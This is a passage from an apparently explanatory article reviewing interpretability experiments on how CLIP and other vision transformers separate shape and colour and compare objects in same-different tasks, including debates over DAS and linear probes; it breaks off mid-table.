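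Standard DAS requires a manual search over the number of dimensions to swap, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out, and the learned mask avoids this. The researcher still has to decide where in the network to apply the method. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to find the right place, notes that this can mean fitting DAS at many sites. Lepori and colleagues trained a new rotation and mask for each property at each layer. Covering all the layers of one network took about 250 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for fine-tuning.

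### Image pairs that isolate one property

DAS is itself a trained model and will learn any shortcut that produces the right answers, so the choice of images matters a lot. To test for colour in the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues start with a base image whose objects differ only in colour, such as a blue star and a red star. The source image contains a red object and is also correctly labelled "different". The edit takes the colour from this red object and inserts it into the blue star, which should change the base image's answer to "same". Copying the source image's answer would leave it at "different", so the edit has to transfer the colour to succeed.

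Other pairs test the opposite change, from "same" to "different". Both images are labelled "same", and the source objects have a colour that is absent from the base image. Inserting this colour into one of the two base objects should change the answer. This change is much easier to produce, since almost any damage to one of two matching objects will make them differ.

Testing both directions makes the scores easier to interpret. If half the pairs go each way, an edit that merely damages an object succeeds on one half and fails on the other, so it scores 50%. An edit with no effect scores close to 0%, because success on every pair requires the answer to change. To score well above 50%, edits must also make two different objects match.

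The procedure for shape is the same, with the properties exchanged. However, if the red source object in the example were also a star, copying the entire object would also change the answer to "same", without isolating its colour. The written description of the pairs specifies the source object's colour but not its shape. How strictly the test separates the two properties therefore depends on how often the shapes differ, although the penalty on the mask discourages copying everything.

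The edit is straightforward in ViT-B/32 because each object occupies one token. In ViT-B/16, each object occupies four tokens, which all share the same rotation and mask. During training, Lepori and colleagues shuffled the source object's four tokens, so the base object's top right token might receive information from the source object's bottom left token. They argue that the edit can then succeed only if each token represents the whole object.

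This requirement is easy to meet for colour, because every patch of a red star shows some red. It is harder to meet for shape, because a patch that contains one point of a star doesn't show the rest of the outline. Its token can represent "star" only after receiving information from the other patches, and early within-object attention could supply that information.

But the edit could also work if each token held only its own part of the object, provided later layers pooled the parts without regard to their positions. The shuffled tokens together still contain every part. Copying a single source token into all four places would be a stricter test. The reported accuracies also come from an easier setting than the training, since the test edits put each source token into the matching position.

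### Results in CLIP

DAS found linear subspaces for colour and for shape in the early layers of CLIP ViT-B/16, in both the discrimination task and RMTS. Lepori and colleagues could take either property from one object and insert it into another, and the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They conclude that at least one function of the perceptual stage is to build disentangled representations of objects, in which one property can change without the other. (DINOv2 gave similar results, and the remaining encoders showed the pattern less strongly.)

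From layer 5 onwards, edits to an object's tokens performed at chance or worse. A score below 50% suggests that many edits no longer had any effect, probably because the other object's tokens had already received the information being edited. This timing fits well with RMTS, where between-object attention peaks at layer 5. In the discrimination task, it peaks at layer 6, one layer after the edits stop working. However, between-object attention is already rising before then, so much of the comparison may take place before the peak.

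Lepori and colleagues also ran a control in which they applied the trained edits but took the information from the other object in the source image, whose colour or shape should not produce the desired answer. Accuracy did not rise above chance, which makes it unlikely that the edits work by transferring something that all the objects' tokens share, such as a summary of the image. The control can still succeed at turning "same" into "different", for the reason given above, but it should fail completely at turning "different" into "same".

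The RMTS scores need more cautious interpretation. In this task, the source object belongs to the pair that the edit leaves unchanged, and the researchers make the source image by changing only that object's colour or shape. If the pair was "same" before, the change makes it "different" and reverses the correct answer for the source image. The edit could then succeed by transferring that answer, without transferring any colour or shape.

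This shortcut is always available in the 25% of images where both pairs are "same". In another 50%, exactly one pair is "same", and the shortcut is available when the source object comes from that pair, which happens half the time. The shortcut is therefore available in 50% of cases, and in the other 50% carrying over the answer gives the wrong result. If DAS could extract only the final answer from a network state, it would score 50%. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this may be why RMTS accuracy stays near 50% in the deep layers, but it can't explain scores well above 50% in the early layers.

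### The dispute over illusory subspaces

A successful edit shows that a subspace *can* control the answer, but it is harder to show that the network normally uses that subspace. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how a subspace can control the output without normally being used. Their example network has one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input $x$, the hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

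With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the output for the source input, even though the edit did not change the third unit, which carries the signal. The edit took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected first unit and transferred it to the dormant second unit.

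Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary", and earlier work had traced how the model represents which name came first. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for this information in the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

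The MLP is a likely place for disconnected directions. It expands a token to 3,072 numbers and then maps them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space don't affect its output. Swapping along the direction that DAS found in this hidden space reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. But the reduction fell to 13.5% when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, and replacing the MLP's entire hidden state had almost no effect, slightly increasing the preference.

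In the residual stream, the swap reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it, and changed the model's predicted name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the MLP. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part that the most relevant later heads cannot read. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the residual stream direction as genuine and recommend using DAS there. Every update to a token passes through its residual stream, so an earlier component can't send a signal around the edit at that position. They also recommend checking a direction's role in the network by means other than the final answer.

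Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, also helped write parts of the paper they criticise.) They argue that a direction with a disconnected part is not suspicious, because a network's states vary across inputs in many directions, and some of that variation will inevitably be in directions that later layers can't read.

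They apply the test for illusions to the small network's third unit, which is the correct answer by design. Part of this unit's direction is also disconnected, since the second and third units can change together so that their effects cancel. With that part removed, the same edit from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This counterexample depends on using the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, which gives 1.8. Scaling it back to length 1 gives an output of 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the small network is too simple for this test to tell the two apart.

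The criticism of the experiments is more persuasive. GPT-2 answers more than 90% of these sentences correctly, and Wu and colleagues regard an edit that changes the answer in only 4.2% of cases as a failure to find anything. They point out that the preference measure can change a lot while the answers stay the same. For example, a drop in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference halfway is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

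A second experiment, on factual knowledge, fitted one direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, almost any network would pass this test. DAS has learned parameters, so it needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The two sides largely agree on where to use DAS. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream of layer 8 and 4% in its MLP. Lepori and colleagues, who cite both papers, edited the residual stream and tested on separate image pairs, so the specific objection about MLP layers doesn't apply to their results.

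The control with the wrong source object gives only limited evidence against an illusory direction. The disconnected part of such a direction varies with the property in question, so an edit along it would also fail when the source object has the wrong colour. A stronger check would be to trace which heads and MLPs write to the colour and shape subspaces and which read from them, as Makelov and colleagues did for the names. Lepori and colleagues leave this to future work.

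### States that the network never normally reaches

Editing the residual stream may produce a state that the network could not have produced by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case in which all the natural states for some class lie within a circle of radius $r$. If one state is at the far right edge and another is at the top, combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, about 41% beyond the radius.

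Whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim being tested. If the unnatural part lies in directions that don't affect later layers, it has no effect on the answer. But it can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They build a small circuit in which adding the average difference between two classes turns an example of one class into the other, as expected. For one of the examples, however, the switch happens only because the addition activates a unit that is inactive for every natural example of both classes. The experiment then gives the expected answer but doesn't show how the circuit normally works.

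This objection does apply to the CLIP experiments. Grant and colleagues, who include Alexa Tartaglini, one of the main study's two lead authors, measured edited residual streams in language models. They found that several common methods moved these states away from the natural distribution, including Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap.

CLIP's fine-tuning images combined every shape with every colour, so unfamiliar combinations are probably not the problem. But an edited representation of a red star may still differ from the one CLIP produces when it sees a red star, for example if CLIP represents some shapes and colours in combination as well as separately. Lepori and colleagues did not measure how far their edited states were from natural ones.

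Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

Even an edit that stays close to natural states may work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which edits relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence and left the models' normal behaviour unchanged. One task was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the researchers trained DAS on the models' residual streams, most of its successes on this task depended mainly on the planted pathways. The share was between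 81% and 100% for the pathways that were easiest to detect. Two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than guessing at identifying these false successes, which were, if anything, closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

To measure how often such pathways occur in unmodified networks, Liu and Chen reran each edited network while holding later units within the range they show on natural inputs. If the edit's effect disappeared, it had depended on unusual activity. This was true of at most 0.8% of successful edits in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models. The highest rate was about 30%, in the larger Qwen2.5-7B on a subject-verb agreement task, but only after the researchers had barred DAS from using the genuine direction and the main directions of variation.

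These figures are fairly reassuring for a study that placed no such restrictions on DAS. But they come from language models, and the check often misses pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. Running the same check on the fine-tuned CLIP would be informative, and it needs only natural images and the network itself.

### How much depends on the linear map

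DAS with a rotation assumes that a network represents each property linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and prove that, under fairly weak conditions, one can match any algorithm to any network if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A sufficiently flexible map performs the computation itself, so its success is not evidence of how the network works.

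The map in the CLIP study is linear, so the proof doesn't undermine the positive result. A rotation's success is informative because rotations are limited in what they can do. DAS also did less well on some of the other encoders, which matters because a method that found separate shape and colour information everywhere would be useless as a test. A network with random weights would be a useful further comparison, because Sutter and colleagues cite earlier cases in which such methods scored above chance even on random networks.

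The failure of the edits from layer 5 onwards is more open to doubt. Sutter and colleagues used a task with the same structure as RMTS, in which a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two and the last two have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third and final layer, much as it does in CLIP's deeper layers. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer.

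This shows that a drop under linear DAS could mean either that the information no longer matters or that it has taken a form that a rotation can't isolate. It doesn't prove that the deep layers use the intermediate results, because a non-linear map can compute a lot by itself. In CLIP, there is some independent support for the explanation that the information no longer matters, because the drop comes at about the depth where attention between objects is strongest.

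The scores are also averages over many images, so an accuracy of 90% could mean that the edits occasionally fail for all shapes or that they nearly always fail for one or two. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a check to run after DAS. The check records whether the swap works in both directions for every pair of inputs, then groups the inputs that are interchangeable with one another. With only 16 shapes and 16 colours, it would be easy to find out which is the case for CLIP.

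Even perfect accuracy would not show that CLIP uses the assumed algorithm, which compares the objects' shapes and colours separately and then combines the results. CLIP could instead join each object's shape and colour into one code and check whether the two codes are identical. Inserting a new colour or shape changes the answer in the same cases under both algorithms. The edits in the early layers therefore support the first step, in which CLIP extracts shape and colour, but don't show how it compares the objects.

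## Testing how later layers compare objects

CLIP could compare colours by a general rule, checking whether two internal codes match, whatever they are. Or it could have memorised the matching pair for each of the 16 colours, such as red with red. Both methods give the same answers on familiar objects. CLIP's high accuracy on new shapes and colours makes plain memorisation unlikely, but the early layers might turn each new colour into something close to a familiar one, so that the later layers never compare anything new. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested the comparison more directly, by inserting colour and shape information that none of their images produces.

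### Giving both objects a new colour or shape

The test uses the colour and shape subspaces that DAS found, but edits both objects instead of one. To turn "different" into "same", the researchers start with two objects that differ in a single property, such as a blue star and a red star, and replace the colour information in both with the same new vector. To turn "same" into "different", they start with two matching objects and insert a different new vector into each. A fully general rule should give the expected answer every time, because it depends only on whether the two vectors are equal.

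They made the new vectors in four ways, the first three of which draw on what the subspace contained for a set of validation images:

- An added vector is the sum of the contents for two randomly chosen objects.
- An averaged vector is the mean of two such contents.
- For a sampled vector, each number comes from a bell curve with the mean and spread of that coordinate, independently of the other numbers.
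- For a random vector, each number comes from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the colour subspace had two coordinates, with red at (2, 2), blue at (4, 4) and green at (6, 6). Adding red and green gives (8, 8), which is outside the range of the three colours. Averaging them gives (4, 4), which is blue. Sampling might give (2.5, 5.7), where each number is plausible but the combination is not, because a real colour's two coordinates are always equal. A random vector might be (0.3, −1.1).

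In CLIP ViT-B/16, the edits succeeded most often with added vectors, followed by averaged ones. Sampled vectors had limited success, and random vectors had none. The edits worked best at layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. Results for CLIP ViT-B/32 were broadly similar.

It may seem odd that sums work better than averages, since sums are less like natural contents. Part of the reason could be how far apart the inserted vectors are. If a coordinate varies across objects with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference between two independent vectors is

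$$\text{natural: } 2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{averaged: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{added: } 4\sigma^2$$

Two sums are therefore typically twice as far apart as two averages. When the edit is meant to produce "different", two averaged colours may be too similar for the network to tell them apart. The better result for sums may then be due mostly to this greater distance rather than to how general the comparison is.

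### What "somewhat abstract" means

Lepori and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat abstract" because it works on sums and averages that the network never saw in fine-tuning, but not on arbitrary vectors. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) provides a good standard for a fully abstract comparison. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on pairs of random vectors, with the two vectors identical in half the pairs, and tested it on new vectors. The network rose above chance almost immediately but needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect.

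Geiger and colleagues also show how such a network can represent equality exactly. For two vectors $a$ and $b$, some hidden units compute $a_i - b_i$ and others compute $b_i - a_i$. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative, and the output layer adds everything up:

$$\sum_i \left[\max(0,\, a_i - b_i) + \max(0,\, b_i - a_i)\right] = \sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

The sum is zero only if the vectors are identical, whatever they represent. A network that computed this sum on CLIP's colour codes would pass the test with all four kinds of vector, so CLIP's comparison is less general.

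It is harder to say how much more general the comparison is than memorisation. The vectors are new to the fine-tuning, but some may resemble codes from CLIP's original training. For example, the average of red and black, which Lepori and colleagues illustrate, may be close to the code for dark red, a colour that appeared many times in that training. Sums, and averages of two shapes, are less likely to resemble codes from the original training, so they are better evidence of generality.

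The network could also pass the test by sorting colours into categories. If the layers after the edit matched each vector to the nearest of 16 stored colours, two identical vectors would always be assigned to the same category, and two different vectors usually would not. Success with new vectors therefore rules out a table of whole objects, or one that fails on any unlisted colour, but not stored categories.

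The inserted "same" vectors are also easier to match than natural ones. Two red stars in an image have slightly different pixels, so their vectors probably differ slightly too, but the edit gives both objects exactly the same vector. The test therefore doesn't measure how much variation the comparison tolerates. The ordinary test images and the photorealistic scenes are better evidence of that.

### Why random vectors might fail

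The failure with random vectors could be due only to their scale. A vector of $k$ standard normal numbers has a length of about $\sqrt{k}$, which is 10 for a subspace of 100 directions and 28 for all 768. Natural contents may have a different length, and their average may be far from zero. Later layers might then receive a signal too weak to affect the answer or so strong that it disrupts other processing. Liu and Chen also cite work showing that such edits have side effects that grow with the distance between the original and edited states.

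However, scale cannot explain the limited success of sampled vectors. Each coordinate of a sampled vector has the natural mean and variance, so the vector's expected squared length is the same as that of natural contents. Two sampled vectors also differ by as much as two natural ones. Sampling loses the relationship between coordinates, as in the (2.5, 5.7) example above.

How much is lost by sampling each coordinate separately depends partly on the axes used to describe the subspace. DAS training doesn't favour any particular set of axes within the subspace, because rotating them leaves every swap between two images unchanged. In the example, if one axis ran along the line through the three colours and the other ran across it, every sampled vector would be on that line. The same subspace could therefore produce better or worse sampled vectors depending on where DAS training happened to stop.

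Sampled and random vectors may also differ from each other in directions that the network never learned to compare. The average codes of 16 colours span at most 16 directions. Noise and other differences between images add some variation, but if the subspace has many more than 16 directions, most of the difference between two random vectors lies in directions along which the training colours hardly varied. Sums and averages of observed contents always lie within the directions those contents span.

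Geiger and colleagues make a related argument about networks whose inputs have a separate unit for each property, such as "circle". If no training object is a circle, that unit is always zero, so training doesn't change the weights attached to it and the network's response to a circle is unpredictable. By analogy, CLIP could have learned a comparison that works generally within the directions its training colours use, but not reliably outside them. This would be a limit on abstraction, but a different one from memorising 16 colours.

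In ViT-B/16, the four kinds of vector also differ in how they fill an object's four tokens. Added and averaged vectors keep the natural differences between patches, because the researchers combine each token of one object with the token in the same position in the other. But they copy a single sampled or random vector into all four tokens. This copying could make the result look less like an object, particularly for shape. It is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, because the results were similar in ViT-B/32, where an object has only one token.

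Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Rescaling random vectors to the natural mean and length would test the effect of scale. Drawing vectors from a distribution that keeps the natural correlations between coordinates would show whether sampled vectors fail because they lose those correlations.

### Changing a pair from "same" to "different"

The edits with new vectors test what the comparison can take as input. Lepori and colleagues also tested how the network represents the result. In the discrimination task, that result is also the final answer, so it is hard to study separately. RMTS requires a judgement about each pair before the final answer, so the researchers could look for an internal representation of "same" that doesn't depend on which objects match.

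At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from a pair's tokens whether the pair was "same" or "different". The probe learns a direction in the residual stream for each judgement, $\mathbf{d}_{\text{same}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_{\text{diff}}$, and chooses the one with the larger dot product. To change a "same" pair to "different", they added the second direction to the states of the pair's objects:

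$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{diff}}$$

In an invented example, the state is (1, 0.5), the probe's direction for "same" is (2, 1), and its direction for "different" is (−2, −1). The state's dot products with these directions are 2.5 and −2.5, so the probe predicts "same". Adding the "different" direction moves the state to (−1, −0.5), which swaps the two dot products and changes the prediction to "different". A long enough added vector will always change the probe's prediction, so the useful test is whether the network's final answer changes too.

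The correct final answer depends on both pairs:

| Edited pair | Other pair | Direction added | Answer before | Expected answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Same | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Different | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Different | Different | Same | Same | Different |

In two of the four cases, the expected final answer is the opposite of the direction added. If the "different" direction simply pushed the network towards answering "different", it would produce the expected answer only when the other pair was "same". An edit that broke the network, so that it always gave one answer, would also fail in half the cases. Reliable success therefore means that later layers combine the edited judgement with the one about the other pair.

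In CLIP ViT-B/16, the probe's accuracy reached its ceiling around layer 5 and stayed there in later layers. The edit succeeded reliably at layer 5 but not in deeper layers. As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the direction that matched the pair's existing judgement, such as the "same" direction to a pair that was already "same". This did not change the answer at any layer, so adding such a vector is not enough by itself to change it.

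These results support an abstract representation because one vector works for pairs with different colours and shapes. They are also fairly independent of the results with new vectors, since a network could recognise matches by looking up 16 stored colours and still record every match in the same way. The flip shows that CLIP has a common format for the outcome, at least at layer 5, but it doesn't show that CLIP reaches the outcome by a general rule.

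The common format might also be limited to familiar objects, since the test images used the 16 shapes and 16 colours from training. One could test this by applying the directions learned from these objects to RMTS images with new shapes and colours. CLIP ViT-B/32 is correct on most of those images, so there are many correct responses that the edits could change.

Adding a direction can also change an answer through a hidden pathway, as it did in a small circuit built by Grant and colleagues. The class switch in that circuit disappeared when they replaced the edited state with the nearest mixture of natural states from the target class. The control in the CLIP study doesn't exclude such a pathway, because it pushes the state further towards the judgement the model already makes. Repeating Grant and colleagues' replacement on the edited pairs in CLIP would be a more relevant check.

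### Why a judgement can be present but have no effect

From layer 6 onwards, the probe can still predict whether a pair is "same" or "different", but the edit no longer reliably changes the answer. As with the colour and shape swaps, the most natural explanation is that other tokens have already received the information. The network doesn't have to erase the judgement from the objects' tokens after using it, so they can keep a copy that later layers don't use, and changing that copy doesn't affect the answer.

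The judgement might have moved to the other pair, to the CLS token, or to background tokens like those Jiang and colleagues studied. The flip experiment shows only where editing stops working, so finding out where the judgement moved would require editing the other tokens too.

The size of the edit might also matter. Researchers who use this method often fix the length of the direction and then search for the best multiplier, whereas Lepori and colleagues found that the probe's weights worked well without rescaling. Adding unscaled weights can still produce a smaller relative change in deeper layers. If states become twice as long while the two classes remain equally easy to separate, an equally confident probe needs weights only half as long, so adding them moves the state a quarter as far relative to its length.

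The researchers tried directions of half and double the length for two other encoders, with little benefit, but the useful test here would be to try longer directions in CLIP's layers 6 to 11. Length alone is less likely to explain why the directions stop working in the middle of the network, because the colour and shape swaps, which insert contents of natural size, stop working there too.

Other networks show a similar difference between the information researchers can read out and the information that affects the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a language model that also handles images. A probe could distinguish spatial problems from logic problems from layer 0 to layer 15, but editing along the direction that separated the two types had the largest effect at layer 5. The probe was perfect at layer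 5, but its accuracy alone would not have identified that layer as the one where editing had the most effect.

Choosing the right layer may not be enough either, because a probe can pick up information that accompanies what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a language model's internal states into many features and found that those closest to a truth probe's direction are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour. In CLIP, the flip at layer 5 is evidence that the network uses something in the probe's direction, but there is no such evidence to support the high probe accuracy in later layers.

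### The same mismatch in a counting network

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a closely related mismatch in a vision transformer trained for a different task. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, pretrained on ImageNet, to count from one to ten objects. The images contained black squares that filled one patch and black rectangles that filled three. They used 100 images for each count, with 75% for training and the rest for testing. The network reached 100% accuracy on both sets.

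To test what the network used, Huang and Chang copied the complete state of selected tokens from one image into another at a single layer. For example, the first image might contain a square and a rectangle, and the second only the square. In the early layers, copying the rectangle's tokens into the second image changed the count from 1 to 2, and replacing the rectangle's tokens in the first image with empty patches changed it from 2 to 1. Both results are expected if the early tokens represent local objects.

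In the middle layers, the researchers copied the square's tokens from one image to the other, which contained the same square. This should not affect the count if the tokens represent only the square. But the network's answer changed from 1 to 2 when the tokens came from the image with two objects, and from 2 to 1 when they came from the image with one. The square's tokens had therefore gained some information about the rest of the image.

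Huang and Chang also trained probes to predict the count from a single object token, the CLS token or a background token. The results differed from the edits in both directions:

- In the middle layers, object tokens affected the answer, although the probe could not predict the count precisely from them.
- In the final layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate on object tokens, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.
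- The CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but replacing it changed the answer only in the final layers.

The results for the late object tokens closely match those in CLIP, where a pair's judgement remained easy to read after the edit had stopped working. The CLS result probably has a different cause. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later additions may outweigh the edit. They call this explanation preliminary and did not test the attention heads that would have to carry the information.

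Their other examples show that the middle-layer information is only approximate. In one test, the source image contained a rectangle and two squares, and the target contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens changed the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8, but never to the source image's count of 3. When the target contained only the two squares, copying their tokens changed the answer from 2 to 3 at layers 6 to 9. The researchers found the same general pattern across the 20 pairs of images they tested.

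The claim that information can affect the answer without being readable is less certain than the claim about the final layers. The probe had to distinguish ten counts, whereas the simplest edits only had to change 1 to 2 or 2 to 1. A token might clearly separate one object from two and still give a poor ten-way prediction. With about 750 training images and 768 numbers per token, the probe may also have had too little data to find a weak signal. A probe trained only on images with one or two objects would be a fairer comparison.

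### Comparing attention with the edits

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the attention measurements and the edits give the following timing. The discrimination and RMTS results come from two separately fine-tuned networks.

| Measurement or edit | Task | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Within-object attention peaks | Both | 3 |
| New colour and shape vectors work best | Discrimination | 2 and 3 |
| Colour and shape swaps perform at chance or worse | Both | 5 onwards |
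| Between-object attention peaks | Discrimination | 6 |
| Between-object attention peaks | RMTS | 5 |
| Probe for a pair's judgement reaches its ceiling | RMTS | About 5, then stays high |
| Flipping a pair's judgement works reliably | RMTS | 5 only |
| Between-pair attention peaks | RMTS | After 5 |

The results consistently place the processing of objects before their comparison. Editing an object's properties works while attention within objects is strongest, and stops working at about the point where the objects attend to each other. In RMTS, the pair's judgement becomes readable and editable just as the objects' properties stop being editable, as expected if layer 5 does much of the comparing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports a broadly similar order, from objects to relations, in vision-language models on another version of the task.

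The evidence for the last step in RMTS, comparing the two judgements, is weaker. The flip shows that later layers use a pair's judgement, but it doesn't show which layers or heads combine the two judgements.

The measurements place the boundary between the stages at different layers. In the discrimination task, swaps stop working at layer 5, but between-object attention peaks at layer 6. This gap could come partly from the numbering, because the state leaving layer 5 is also the state entering layer 6, so an edit to it can be labeled with either number. The gap also fits a gradual transition, since within-object attention remains strong through layer 5 while between-object attention is already rising.

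## Comparison across pretraining objectives

CLIP's two-stage processing could come from its pretraining, or any vision transformer might learn to solve same-different tasks this way. Lepori and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to five other base-size vision transformers: DINOv2, a supervised ImageNet classifier, DINO, MAE and a network with random initial weights. Only CLIP and DINOv2 developed two clear stages. These two had by far the most pretraining data, but the pretrained networks also all had different objectives, so it is hard to tell whether the data or the objective made the difference.

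### Accuracy and stages in six networks

| Pretraining | Images | Two stages | Discrimination | RMTS | Photorealistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400M | Clear | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142M | Clear, slightly less clean | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| Supervised ImageNet | 14.2M | Loose | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28M | No | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28M | No | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
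| None (random weights) | None | No | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Lepori and colleagues don't set a numerical threshold for calling a network two-stage, so the column on stages follows their descriptions of the attention heatmaps. In DINO and MAE, local and global heads are mixed throughout the network. The network that started from random weights has almost no local heads after learning the discrimination task.

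The pretrained networks all got at least 99.7% of their training images right on both tasks, so the test scores mainly reflect how well they generalised. In discrimination, the network trained from random weights got 95.9% of the training images right but only 80.5% of the test images, which suggests some memorisation. In RMTS, it got only 49.2% right even on the training images.

More pretraining data doesn't always bring higher accuracy. MAE was pretrained on about an eleventh as many images as the ImageNet classifier and shows no stages, yet it scored higher on both tasks. Its 4.1-point lead on RMTS is about eight times the standard error from drawing 6,400 test images for each network. But the table gives only one result per network, so it doesn't show variation between fine-tuning runs, which was large for CLIP in some of Tartaglini and colleagues' experiments.

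On the photorealistic scenes, only CLIP did better than guessing. With 1,024 images, a network that guesses will usually score within three points of 50%, and the other five networks all did. DINOv2 may still have information about the relation in these scenes. Half of the scenes are "same", so a network that always answered "different" would also score 50%. Such a bias is plausible because the random rotations often make identical objects look different. Tartaglini and colleagues found that miscalibration explained part, but not all, of the poor generalisation in their own networks. A score without a fixed cut-off, like the one Puebla and Bowers used, would distinguish a biased network from one that can't tell the scenes apart.

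### Later comparisons in DINOv2

DINOv2 matches CLIP on RMTS, and its attention follows a similar order. In the discrimination task, within-object attention peaks at layer 3, followed by between-object attention and then attention to the background. In RMTS, within-object attention also peaks at layer 3, between-object attention at layer 8 and between-pair attention at layer 11, the last layer. CLIP's between-object attention peaks at layer 5 in RMTS, so DINOv2 seems to compare the objects three layers later, or about a quarter of the network's depth.

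The between-pair attention peak in the last layer (layer 11) probably contributes little to the answer. When one pair's tokens attend to the other pair there, the attention updates the attending tokens, but no later layer can pass the update to the CLS token, so it has no effect unless the classifier also reads the patch tokens. The network could still compare the two pairs through weaker between-pair attention in earlier layers, or the CLS token could collect both judgements directly.

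The peaks also exclude layer 0, where every type of attention spikes in DINOv2. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this spike might be an artefact of the position vectors. DINOv2's pretraining used 518×518-pixel images, which make a 37×37 grid of patches, whereas the same-different images make a 16×16 grid. The network therefore has to interpolate its position vectors to fit the smaller grid, which could disturb attention in the first layer. This explanation is untested, but a simple check would be to measure attention on 518×518-pixel images, which need no interpolation.

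The claim that DINOv2 has two stages depends on excluding layer 0 and treating the spike there as irrelevant to the task. If layer 0 counted, DINOv2's peaks would apparently all fall in that layer and so have no order.

### Shape, colour and "same" in the other encoders

The interchange interventions separate the encoders much as the attention measurements do. Shape and colour were highly disentangled in DINOv2, as in CLIP, and less so in the other four networks. Adding a "same" or "different" direction to a pair's tokens also worked extremely well in DINOv2 but much less well in the ImageNet classifier, DINO and MAE. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these three don't use a single representation of "same" that is independent of the objects' appearance.

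However, MAE gets 93.4% of RMTS images right, so it must represent the relation within each pair in some form. It might have separate codes for matching colours and matching shapes, or encode the relation in tokens that the edit didn't change. Memorisation could also contribute to its accuracy, since a network could in principle learn the 256 possible identical pairs one by one.

In the experiment with new colour and shape vectors, however, most of the other encoders behaved largely like CLIP, including those without clear stages. The comparison that Lepori and colleagues call "somewhat abstract" therefore doesn't seem to require the two-stage pattern. CLIP and DINOv2 more likely differ from the other encoders in how they represent the result of the comparison. This conclusion is tentative because the new vectors enter through the subspaces that DAS found, which work less well in the weaker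 encoders.

### Does disentanglement help networks generalise?

A network that represents shape and colour separately should more easily handle new combinations of familiar shapes and colours. To test this, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the six networks again on images where each shape appeared in only two colours. These images included every shape and every colour, but only 32 of the 256 combinations.

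| Pretraining | Discrimination, familiar | Discrimination, unseen combinations | RMTS, familiar | RMTS, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| Supervised ImageNet | 95.7% | 95.7% | 92.3% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 92.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
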